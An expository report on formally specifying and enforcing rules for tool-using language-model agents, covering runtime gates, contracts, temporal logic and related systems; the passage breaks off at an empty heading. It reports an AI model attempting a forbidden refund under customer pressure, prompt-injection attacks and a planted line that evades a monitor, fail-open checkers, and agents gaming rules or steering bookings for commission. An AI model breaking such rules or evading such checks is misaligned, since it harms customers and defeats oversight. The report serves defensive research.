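# Formal behavioral specifications for language-model agents and their tool use

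## Agents, tool calls and the rules written for them

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is one request to run a named function with given arguments, such as looking up an order, refunding $54 to a credit card or sending an email. Agents answer customers, edit code and move money, and the people who deploy them have rules about how they should do it, such as which step comes first or who may see a customer's file. A formal behavioral specification states these rules in a language precise enough for an ordinary program to check the agent's conduct against them. Much of the work on these specifications concerns the moment just before a call runs, because many calls, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

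### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The program around the model, the application, does the running, usually in a loop:

1. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with its name and the arguments it takes. The code behind the tools stays with the application.
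2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The application runs the function and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The application sends the longer conversation back to the model, which either requests another call or writes its final answer. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the requests stop.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a mock shop with 15 tools and a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle. In a correct run, the agent might call `find_user_id_by_name_zip` to get the customer number, `get_order_details` to get the order, and then `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the item and the payment method for the refund.

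The trace is the ordered record of those calls, their arguments and their results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds to each entry the state of the relevant stored data just before the call, because a rule may depend on facts that no tool has returned yet.

Checking an agent's behavior requires the whole record of a run, because some violations don't show in the final result or in any single call. Yao and colleagues score a run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. They point out that an agent can file a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the shop's rules, and still get a full score. Reading a stranger's order doesn't change the database either. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, therefore use a stricter measure, the safe success rate, which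 is the share of tasks completed correctly with no violation on the way. Checking each call separately is also not enough, because an instruction hidden in an email or a web page can steer an agent through a harmful sequence of calls that are individually ordinary (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

### A rule in the prompt and a rule at the gate

The rules for a job usually already exist in ordinary language, in a text this report calls the manual. Among other things, the retail manual in τ-bench requires the agent to authenticate every customer at the start and to cancel an order only while it is still pending. Yao and colleagues put the whole manual into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation begins.

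A rule in the prompt influences the model's output but does not guarantee compliance. The model computes its next output from everything in its context, including the manual, the results of earlier calls and the customer's pleading. The rule is often enough to determine that output, but step 3 of the loop does not depend on the rule. If the model requests a forbidden refund and nothing else intervenes, the application issues it.

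Kamath and colleagues observed Claude Sonnet 4.5 making such a request. A simulated customer had paid by credit card and wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. Her script told her to call any refusal unacceptable and threaten a complaint. The manual in the system prompt prohibited this refund, but the model tried to issue it anyway. Across the retail and airline tasks, conformance (the share of runs that satisfy the rules) was 77.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5, both 2025 models. A better model may well raise the percentage, but it would not change step 3.

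A gate is a program that changes step 3 by checking each proposed call against the policy before the function runs. The policy is a set of rules, written in a formal language, that define which traces are acceptable. The gate adds the proposed call to the trace so far and works out whether the longer trace still satisfies the policy. If it does, the function runs; otherwise the gate blocks the call, regardless of what the customer wrote or how the model reasoned. The loop continues after a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes how an application can return an error message in place of a result, which the model then takes into account. In the PayPal case, once Kamath and colleagues enforced the rule from outside the model, the agent declined the refund and passed the customer to a human.

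Security engineers call this arrangement a reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other institutions, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and should pass every request it makes through the monitor. A monitor inside the application can't always do this. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of those calls after they have finished, too late to block them. The policy must also express what its authors meant, because the monitor enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a sound one. The position paper lists verifying that policies match people's intentions as an open research problem.

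A policy is built from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a call, its arguments, its result or the state of the system. Ordinary code can decide some predicates, such as "the refund exceeds $200". Others, such as "this email contains private data", have no simple test, so the policy relies on a judge, a language model or classifier that answers yes or no and sometimes makes mistakes.

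### Five rules for a customer-service agent

Take an online shop whose agent can look up customers, read orders, issue refunds and send email. The shop has five rules for it:

- R1: Identify the customer before reading an order.
- R2: Refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer holds.
- R3: Refund one customer at most $200 a day.
- R4: A confirmation email eventually follows every refund.
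- R5: No email to an outside address contains private data.

R1 and R2 come from the τ-bench manual. The other three resemble examples in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) for an assistant that handles email and payments. A program needs different information to check each of the five rules, even though they look similar in English.

R1 requires a successful lookup earlier in the trace. Even this simple rule needs several conditions when written out. Kamath and colleagues require an earlier call to the tool that finds customers by email, a result other than "user not found", an order that exists, and a match between the customer found and the order's owner. Without the match, a caller could truthfully identify herself and then read a neighbor's order. The formula is also too strict in one respect. The manual accepts a name and zip code as well, but the printed rule mentions only the email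 lookup, so it would reject a customer who gave those instead.

To check R2, the gate needs both the call's arguments and the shop's stored data. The call names a payment method, but the trace may not contain the order's records, which show whether the customer originally paid with it, so the gate must be able to query the database. Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts a refund if the payment method matches the one on the order or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". The second condition alone would allow a refund to anyone's gift card. This does no harm in τ-bench because the formula can rely on the shop's own tools to reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile.

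R3 requires a running total, because refunds of $120 and $90 are each allowed but together break the rule. For such a cap, Ray keeps one counter for each recipient and day, and checks before every payment whether the counter plus the new amount stays within the limit. The date has to come from a clock the agent cannot influence. The counter must also persist after the conversation ends, or a customer could get around the cap by hanging up and starting again.

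R4 concerns a future event, so at the time of the refund, neither the trace nor the database shows whether the email will be sent.

R5 depends on what an email means. Code can check whether an email address belongs to the company, but a judge has to decide whether a friendly paragraph reveals somebody's illness or home address. The judge may let a leak through or hold back a harmless email. For a given judge, a setting that catches more leaks will usually also hold back more harmless emails.

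### Safety and liveness

The distinction between safety and liveness separates R4 from the other four. Leslie Lamport drew it in 1977 for proofs about programs with several processes, and Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) gave a precise definition of liveness.

A safety property forbids something bad from happening. Any trace that violates it does so at a definite point, and no continuation can repair the violation. For example, a call that sends a refund to the wrong account violates R2, and the trace still contains the forbidden refund even if a later transfer returns the money. R1, R3 and R5 are also safety properties.

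A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every unfinished trace can still be continued into one that satisfies it. R4 has the form Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to", in which every event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. However long the agent goes without sending the confirmation email after a refund, it could still send it in the next call, so no observer can declare the rule broken while the run continues.

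This difference matters for a gate because a violation of a safety property involves a particular call that it can block. Under R4, the refund is harmless when it happens, and the fault is that a later call never comes. Ray proves that no gate that acts only before calls run can enforce a rule of this form without also interfering with compliant runs. Alpern and Schneider reasoned about executions that go on forever, but an agent's run normally ends, and R4 can then be judged definitively. That verdict is useful for measuring agents, but it doesn't help a customer who is still waiting.

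A rule can also combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Do nothing until you have identified the customer" may simply forbid any other call before the identification, which is purely a safety property. Read strictly, it also requires the identification to happen eventually, which is a liveness property.

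### Origins

The field began with robots. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate household rules, such as not picking up the pie before the fish is in the fridge, from English into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Experts checked the formulas, and software turned them into an automaton, a machine with states that reads the robot's actions one at a time and rejects forbidden ones. In a simulated home, with one to five rules per task, GPT-4 followed the rules in 54% to 62% of runs when they were only in its prompt. With the automaton and the checked formulas, it followed them in every run and still completed 98% of the tasks. With unchecked formulas, 84% of runs were safe in one set of tasks and 94% in the other, and completion fell to 76% and 88%. The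 automaton also handled duties like R4 in a limited way. It treated stopping as an action and rejected it if the agent still had a duty outstanding.

General rule languages for agents followed in 2025. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, presented theirs as the first framework for customizable runtime rules on language-model agents, and Kamath and colleagues' language for rules over whole traces came later that year. Dantas and colleagues, who searched the literature in late May 2026, included 38 studies from 2022 onward. By then, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) had extended enforcement to dependencies that cross from one agent to another. Two systems from that summer center on temporal rules over tool calls. *VIGIL* (2026) reduces each decision to a single query to a logic solver, and *AgentLTL* (2026) uses the rules to train agents as well as to check them.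 *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reported that a gate can raise task success by blocking calls that would have silently corrupted the data. In October, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found that the defenses shipped with agents still mostly check rules call by call. The newest system, from Google DeepMind in November, checks a call's effects rather than the call itself. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, run each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system, observe what it does, and commit the changes only if the policy permits them.

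## Types, preconditions and postconditions for single tools

Every tool already comes with a small formal specification. Its schema, a machine-readable description that the developer writes, fixes the tool's name, its arguments, the type of each argument and which arguments a call must include. For the shop's refund tool it might amount to this:

```
refund(order_id: string, amount: number, payment_method: string)
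all three arguments required
```

A program can check a call against this schema without any data about the shop. It rejects a call with no amount, or with the amount spelled out in words. It accepts `refund("W2378", 54, "paypal_881")`. If the customer paid for order W2378 by credit card, that call breaks R2, the rule that refunds go only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer holds. The PayPal identifier is a valid string and might be the right one for another order. A developer can narrow a type, for instance by capping the amount, but the acceptable payment methods depend on the order, and the developer writes the schema before any orders exist.

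Coding agents make many bad tool calls that a schema cannot catch. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,801 tool calls by one such agent and confirmed that 9,595 assumed something false about the environment. Only 12.7% of these violated a tool's schema, and in runs that solved their task the share was under 2%. Most of the others named a file that did not exist or imported missing Python code. The paper's checker, also called StateMirror, turns the assumptions behind a proposed call into predicates such as "this path exists" and tests them against the live workspace, in a median of 1.5 milliseconds. On 2,508 labeled calls, 94% of its warnings were correct, and the reported scores imply that it caught about 72% of the bad calls. When it cannot decide a predicate, it lets the call through. This is sensible for imports, because a missing one usually just produces an error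 message, but a checker for a refund tool should block the call instead.

### A contract for the refund tool

The usual notation for such assumptions is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. C is a piece of code, P is its precondition and Q is its postcondition. The triple means that if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Hoare intended the triple to be proved before the code runs. The people who deploy an agent often cannot see a tool's code, so a gate tests P just before the call and Q just after it.

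With R2 as its precondition, the contract for refunding amount *a* on order *o* to payment method *m* looks like this:

```
{ order o exists
  and ( m = paid_with(o)
        or ( m is a gift card and m ∈ methods(owner(o)) ) ) }

refund(o, a, m)

{ balance(m) = old balance(m) + a
  and every other balance = its old value }
```

The existence test comes first because `paid_with(o)` has no value for an order that does not exist, which would leave the gate with an undefined comparison. The test on `methods(owner(o))`, the payment methods in the owner's profile, closes the gift-card loophole in Kamath and colleagues' formula.

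The precondition covers the agent's request, and the postcondition covers the tool's work. The postcondition catches a refund service that reports success but credits the customer nothing, or credits them twice. Its last line is needed to rule out a tool that pays the right account but also drains another. A gate can block a call whose precondition fails, but the postcondition can be tested only after the money has moved. If it fails, the gate can only raise an alarm, try to reverse the payment, or keep the agent from relying on the result.

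A contract of this kind applies to one call and one state, so it can express R1, which requires an earlier customer lookup, only if some program stores a flag such as "customer identified" in the state. Temporal logic, covered in the next section, expresses rules about order directly. Someone also has to write a contract for each tool, unless a system such as Contract2Tool infers it from evidence. Contract2Tool belongs with the methods for learning rules from agent logs.

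### Filtering tools and their results

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, built a complete agent framework around Hoare triples. ToolGate keeps a typed symbolic state, a set of entries that each consist of a key, a value and a type, and treats these entries as the trusted facts. For a question about today's weather in New York, the state starts with the query, the location and the date. When the model asks for a tool, the framework proceeds as follows:

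1. A search over tool descriptions retrieves candidates, ten by default, and a ranking model scores them.
2. ToolGate removes every candidate whose precondition is false in the current state. A weather tool, for example, requires that the state contain a location.
3. The model fills in the arguments of a remaining tool, and the tool runs.
4. ToolGate tests the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result passes, its values enter the trusted state. If it fails, ToolGate discards it, leaves the state as it was and tries the next candidate.

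Step 2 amounts to setting some probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. If p(t) is the ranking score of tool t, and S ⊨ P(t) means that the tool's precondition holds in state S, the chance of choosing t becomes

p\*(t) = p(t) · 1[S ⊨ P(t)] / Σ p(t′) · 1[S ⊨ P(t′)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all candidates. In the weather example, the first tool returned 72 degrees and sunshine but no humidity, which its postcondition required. ToolGate threw the answer away and got a complete one from the second tool.

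Liu and colleagues measured how much ToolGate's preconditions and postconditions each contribute on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to working tool servers. With GPT-5.2, the full system solved 57.0% of tasks on average. It solved 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions, and 37.6% with neither. The order was the same with DeepSeek V3.2, so checking results seems to matter more than checking calls. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all calls, 17.6% on the precondition and 11.8% on the postcondition. The most common postcondition failure was a tool that reported success but returned nothing. ToolGate's lead over the best rival method, which solved 51.5%, is less certain because each group contains only 33 to 45 tasks, so the lead amounts to two or three tasks per group.

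All of this measures task completion. ToolGate would need changes before it could enforce R2. Its preconditions are formally functions of the state alone, and the published algorithm tests them before the model fills in the arguments, so a refund tool would pass or fail before the recipient was specified. (The rejection statistics do list invented identifiers among the precondition failures, which suggests that the system in the experiments checked arguments too.) The retry in step 4 is more dangerous. Discarding an incomplete weather report is harmless, but a refund may have gone through even though its confirmation lacks a field. If it has, and the framework then calls another refund tool, the customer gets the money twice.

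### Prompted, checked or impossible

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied how far existing agents come with contracts. They place the triple around a different call, the one in which the program queries the model. Its precondition restricts when the program asks and with what input, and its postcondition restricts which replies the program accepts. If the reply names a tool to run, this postcondition does the work of a gate. Further constraints sit in the request itself, as instructions or output formats. The study grades every constraint by how strongly the program makes it hold:

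- Prompt-only: the program asks the model to comply and never verifies that it did. R2 as a sentence in the system prompt is an example.
- Code-checked: the program tests the value and rejects or repairs a violation, for instance by comparing the payment method with the order's record.
- Capability-bound: the model lacks the means to break the constraint. A refund tool without a payment-method argument, which always pays back the way the customer paid, cannot send the money elsewhere. (It also cannot use the gift card that R2 permits.)

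The sample covers 496 call sites, the places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. They come from 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, with 13.4 million lines of code in total. Code does not show which checks are missing, so Weng and colleagues needed an independent standard to compare it with. One AI agent described what each call site has to achieve, and a second derived the necessary constraints from that description without seeing the code. A third listed the constraints that the code contains, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments to check these steps, reviewing some in full and others by sample.

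The programs failed to meet 63% of 2,699 necessary constraints. They covered only some values or paths for 39% of the constraints, omitted 15% entirely, permitted what the constraint forbids for 5%, and checked too late or too weakly for 4%. Of the constraints that programs placed in the request to the model, 67% were left to the prompt alone. Across all phases, programs left 268 constraints on form, such as a maximum list length, to the prompt, although ordinary code could have decided them. Only 25% of the constraints that called for a capability limit had one, while 40% had a code check instead and 8% had just an instruction in the prompt. Although 82% of call sites ran code checks both before and after the model call, only 5.3% satisfied their whole contract.

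The 5.3% figure makes these agents look worse than they are. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would list somewhat different necessary constraints, and a call site fails if it misses a single one. The researchers also ruled out 1,407 of the 1,697 gaps as security threats, and the missing constraint itself lay on the path to an exploit in only 114. Those 114 gaps amounted to 60 distinct faults, of which the researchers triggered 38. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, which is good evidence that the gaps that matter take little work to close.

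In one example, Gemini CLI has an optional policy checker that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. Five of the six paths through the checker's code allow the call, including when the model's reply is empty, when the reply cannot be parsed, and when the request fails.

### Proofs and expert verdicts

A code check has to determine at the time of a call whether the call is acceptable. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to submit each tool call with a formal proof that it respects the contract. A gate called the Airlock runs the call only if a small proof-checking program accepts the proof. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, and the guarantee doesn't depend on who found the proof or why.

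The contract contains a constraint C that must hold at every moment, such as "at most 2,000 euros committed". Each tool has a model D(i, s, s′), which specifies the states s′ that may arise while the tool runs on input i from state s. For each call the agent must prove that D admits at least one state s′, and that every state it admits satisfies C. To restrict a tool with a precondition Pre, Ciliberto and colleagues leave its code untouched and narrow its model:

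D_Pre(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′)

When Pre is false, the narrowed model admits no state. The claim that every admitted state satisfies C is then trivially true, but the claim that at least one state is admitted is false, so no valid proof exists and the tool doesn't run.

Pre takes the call's input as well as the state, so it can express R2 directly. The input i contains the payment method, and Pre is the precondition from the refund contract above. The proof must also cover every state compatible with what the agent can see. An agent that cannot see how the customer paid therefore cannot prove that a card is the right method, even if it guesses correctly.

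In the worked example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a family's agent orders a trip from a travel agency's agent. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros. The job's goal, confirmed bookings for three nights and a granted visa, is the precondition of the tool that releases the fee. When the agency's agent tries to collect the fee while the visa is still pending, the call fails. Once the agent can prove that the goal is met, the Airlock pays without further approval from the family.

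The framework uses expert tools for conditions that have no formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family. Before the work starts, both parties agree on an expert, which may be a language model with a fixed prompt, a vision model or a human reviewer. The tool consults the expert and records the verdict in the state. The contract refers only to this record, and forbids booking a hotel without a recorded rating of at least 7. In the example, the agency's agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the hotel has no rating. The expert then gives the hotel a 5. When the agent asks again, it gets the same 5, because the tool stores its verdict for a given hotel and set of evidence. Hotel Aurora receives an 8, and its booking succeeds.

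R5, the ban on private data in outside email, could work the same way, with a send tool that requires a recorded verdict of "no private data" for that exact text. The proof would guarantee that no email leaves without the verdict, but not that the verdict is correct. If the judge overlooks a mention of an illness in the third paragraph, the stored verdict makes that mistake permanent for that email.

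### When the state is out of date

A contract can give the wrong result when the state it relies on is out of date, and other people and services keep changing the outside system. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) likens the tool results in an agent's prompt to cached copies, with the outside system remaining the source of truth. ToolGate's trusted state is also such a copy, and its algorithm has no step that expires old entries. In the framework's sample contract for listing a directory, the postcondition accepts a listing only if it matches the file system as the symbolic state describes it. If another program has since added a file, the tool returns the correct listing, but ToolGate discards it because it doesn't match the outdated state. Liu and colleagues describe the contract as simplified and acknowledge that they evaluated the system in a largely static environment.

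Reading live data, as StateMirror does, removes this problem but leaves a gap between the check and the effect. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day and two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Both checks read 9 and correctly allow the transfer, and the team ends up at 11. R3, the daily refund cap, would fail the same way for a customer with two conversations open. Human approval can make this gap much longer, because other payments may go through while a manager considers the request. The pattern is common in agents' work. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) labeled 66 multi-step tasks by hand and found that in 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could change in between.

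A gate can guard against outdated approvals by running the check and the payment in one database transaction, reserving the money when it approves the call, or repeating the check immediately before the payment. Peng and Wu built a system that coordinates these techniques while keeping the rules separate from the tools' code. In scripted tests without a language model, it prevented the outdated approvals that other gates let through. These techniques require a data store that supports them, and a bank or hotel chain will not usually join the shop's transaction.

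For outside services, Ciliberto and colleagues require the tool's model to include whatever others may change during the call. They also pay close attention to what a record claims. "The hotel confirmed the booking at 3 p.m." remains true after a cancellation, but "the booking is confirmed" does not. In R2, a correct record of how the customer paid likewise remains true, but whether the customer still holds a certain gift card can change. The gate should therefore look up the card in the same transaction as the refund.

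The postcondition on the balance works least well. The shop keeps the gift-card balances, but if the customer spends from the card while the refund runs, the final balance won't match the expected one, even though nobody made a mistake. Testing for a ledger entry for this particular refund would be safer. The shop cannot read a credit card account, which is held by the customer's bank, so a gate can confirm at most that the payment company reported accepting the refund.

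## Temporal logic over sequences of tool calls

Linear temporal logic can express both R1, which requires a customer lookup before any orders are read, and R4, which requires a confirmation email after every refund. Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and interpreted it over executions that never end. An agent's run ends, so many researchers use LTLf, the same logic interpreted over finite traces. Dantas and colleagues, for example, define a plan as safe if its trace satisfies an LTLf formula.

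### Formulas on a finite trace

Each step of the trace is one tool call with its arguments and result, and each predicate is true or false at each step. R1 and R4 need four predicates:

- `identify`: the call looks up a customer and finds one.
- `read`: the call reads an order.
- `refund`: the call issues a refund.
- `confirm`: the call sends a confirmation email.

Formulas combine predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and the temporal operators:

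| Formula | True at step *i* if |
|---|---|
| X φ (next) | step *i*+1 exists and φ is true there |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at step *i* or some later step |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at step *i* and every later step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at step *i* or some later step, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to that one |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. The two rules become:

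```
R1:  ¬read W identify
R4:  G (refund → F confirm)
```

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write "refund only after a policy check" in the same form as R1. The weak until is important because an ordinary until would require an identification in every run, so an agent that only told a caller the opening hours would break the rule.

Suppose the shop forbids two refunds in a row and writes G (refund → X ¬refund). A run whose last call is a refund violates this formula, because X is false when there is no next step. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) includes a second operator, weak next, which is true at the last step. Replacing X with weak next gives the intended rule.

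LTLf cannot express some simple patterns, such as the requirement that every second call writes to a log, whatever the calls in between do. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi extended LTLf with regular expressions. The extended logic can express such patterns and requires essentially no extra computation.

### R1 as an automaton

Software can translate any LTLf formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The automaton for R1 has three states and starts in "waiting":

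| State | after `identify` | after `read` | after any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | cleared | violated | waiting |
| cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

It accepts a trace that ends in "waiting" or "cleared". The water-bottle return from τ-bench has three calls:

1. `find_user_id_by_name_zip` finds the customer, and the automaton moves from "waiting" to "cleared".
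2. `get_order_details` leaves it in "cleared".
3. `return_delivered_order_items` also leaves it in "cleared", so it accepts the trace.

Now suppose the agent mistypes the zip code:

1. `find_user_id_by_name_zip` returns "user not found". The predicate `identify` is false, and the automaton stays in "waiting".
2. The agent calls `get_order_details` anyway, and the automaton moves to "violated".
3. The agent repeats the lookup with the right zip code and finds the customer. The automaton stays in "violated" and rejects the trace.

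The second trace contains both a successful lookup and an order, so a checker that ignored their order would pass it.

A gate can compute the transition for `get_order_details` before the call runs because the tool's name is enough to tell whether `read` holds. If the gate blocks the call, it must also remove it from the trace, as Xiao and colleagues' system does. The automaton then stays in "waiting", and the agent can still identify the customer and try again. The gate stores only the current state, so checks don't take longer as the conversation grows.

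### R4 before the run ends

While a run continues, a monitor needs more than "satisfied" and "violated", because either result can be permanent or temporary. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo et al., 2014) therefore uses four verdicts. For R1, "cleared" means permanently satisfied, "violated" means permanently violated, and "waiting" means satisfied for now. As the paper notes, the monitor can stop once a verdict is permanent.

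R4 never gets that far. Its automaton has two states, "settled" and "owing". A refund moves it to "owing", and a confirmation moves it back:

| Call | State afterwards | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| read an order | settled | temporarily satisfied |
| refund $120 | owing | temporarily violated |
| read an order | owing | temporarily violated |
| send a confirmation | settled | temporarily satisfied |
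| refund $30 | owing | temporarily violated |

If the run ends here, the last verdict becomes final and the trace violates R4, although one more email would have reversed that verdict. For this reason, *MENTOR* (2026) treats ending the job as a separate call and blocks that call while duties are outstanding. A stricter rule, G (refund → X confirm), requires the email to be the next call after a refund, and any other call at that point violates the rule permanently.

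### Calls that carry data

The R1 formula lacks the match between the customer and the order's owner that Kamath and colleagues require. Once the agent has identified customer A, the automaton stays in "cleared" and accepts every later `read`, including one of customer B's order. The predicates `identify` and `read` do not specify a customer, so the formula cannot require the same customer in both places. The repair is to give each predicate a variable and quantify over it:

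```
R1:  for every customer c:   ¬read(c) W identify(c)
```

Here `identify(c)` means that the lookup found customer c, and `read(c)` means that the call reads an order belonging to c. A program can check this with one copy of the automaton per customer. Identifying A moves only A's copy to "cleared". B's copy is still in "waiting", so reading B's order moves it to "violated". The program can create a copy when a customer first appears, because until then that copy would have stayed in "waiting". It therefore doesn't need a list of all customers in advance, but it does need the shop's database to find out who owns an order.

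R4 has the same defect. A single confirmation email sent after two refunds satisfies G (refund → F confirm) for both. Adding a reference number r to both predicates makes the formula require a separate confirmation for each refund.

Limits on running totals, such as R3's daily cap, also need arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues keep the counters outside the automaton. Their program checks whether a total is within its limit and passes only the result, true or false, to the automaton. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) covers a richer logic in which a formula can also compare a number with its value one step later, for example to specify that a balance never falls.

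Rules with variables help only if the trace records the relevant facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied temporal rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. A typical rule requires approval for an object before any destructive action on it. The study first tested five generic rules that ignore the calls' arguments. These rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so each rule in effect banned a type of action, which a list of forbidden verbs could have done equally well.

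More specific rules, such as those about where a payee's details came from, were better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary work. They also gave attackers a new way to evade detection, because outsiders write some of the text in the trace. One planted line defeated a simple check of this kind in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the specific lookup that produced them prevented this evasion without losing detections or adding false alarms.

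### AgentLTL's language and score

*AgentLTL* combines temporal operators, predicates on calls and quantifiers in one rule language. `Called(t)` is true if the agent called tool t, `CalledWith` also checks the arguments, and `CalledN` counts calls. `Before(s, t)` checks whether the first call of s comes before the first call of t, and `InOrder` does the same for a longer sequence. Quantifiers range over values that a program extracts from the trace, such as every file name that a tool returned. The checker substitutes each value into the formula and tests the result.

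The language differs from textbook LTLf in a way that could trip up a rule writer. Its built-in predicates look at the whole trace, whatever the current step. The formula G (Called(refund) → F Called(confirm)) therefore accepts a run in which the email went out before the refund. Rules about order have to use `Before` or `InOrder`, so R1 becomes:

```
Before(find_user, get_order)  ∨  ¬Called(get_order)
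```

The second half is needed because `Before` is false if either tool never ran. This version still counts a failed lookup as an identification and still has the customer A problem. A rule writer can fix these faults with a custom predicate, which can inspect the results and the current position.

With quantifiers, a rule can also require that every specific name in the agent's final answer, such as a file path or function, appeared in some tool's output. The researchers tested this grounding rule on 160 questions about where 16 Python projects define a given function or class. Only text from files the agent had opened counted. With the default prompt, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers passed. The researchers suspect that models answer from memory, though some agents worked out the path from a directory listing.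 Long answers are also more likely to fail, since one unsupported name is enough.

A refusal always passes because it names nothing. When a stricter prompt told the models to refuse if they lacked evidence, refusals made up 92% and 71% of the passing answers from the two larger models. A wrong answer can also pass, because the rule checks that the names have a source but not that the claim about them is true. For example, an agent can open a file and name it as the location of a function that is defined elsewhere.

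For a whole procedure, AgentLTL gives each rule a weight and computes a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose a procedure has three calls: find the customer, read the order, and refund it. AgentLTL's standard weights can be used to score two faulty runs. Run A reads the order before identifying the customer. Run B makes the calls in the right sequence but refunds the wrong card.

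| Rule | Weight | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three calls in order | 4.0 | violated | satisfied |
| Customer lookup before order | 3.0 | violated | satisfied |
| Order before refund | 3.0 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Exactly one refund | 3.0 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Order number as the customer gave it | 1.5 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Exact arguments of the refund | 1.0 | satisfied | violated |

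The weights add up to 15.5. Run A scores 1 − 7/15.5 = 0.55, and run B scores 1 − 1/15.5 = 0.94. The low weight on exact arguments makes sense for AgentLTL's own benchmark of arithmetic tasks, where one early mistake makes every later argument wrong. For a shop, it means that a refund to a stranger's card lowers the score only slightly. The shop would need its own weights or a separate pass-or-fail test for R2.

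### The score as a training reward

A score between 0 and 1 can reward a model for partial progress, which a pass-or-fail verdict cannot do. The AgentLTL researchers used it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model made 16 attempts at each of 300 short tasks, and each attempt earned

reward = 0.5 · C + 0.25 · A + 0.25 · e^(−d)

A is 1 for the correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. The distance d is a weighted count of the edits that turn the agent's trace into a reference trace. A call to the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5 to d, and a wrong, missing or extra call adds 1.

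| Test tasks | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 with patterns absent from training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 39 with unfamiliar tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 360 from the full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.56 | 0.78 |

After training, the model's average number of calls on the full benchmark fell from 50.5 to 9.1. However, it got worse on one pattern, a small nested loop, where it solved six of seven tasks before training and one after.

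The gains on new patterns and new tool names are good evidence that the model learned more than fixed sequences of calls. It is unclear how much the temporal rules contributed, because the other half of the reward depended on correct answers and similarity to the reference trace, and a program had generated the rules from that same trace. The tools were also simple arithmetic functions that never failed, unlike the tools a shop would use.

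### Contracts between agent and environment

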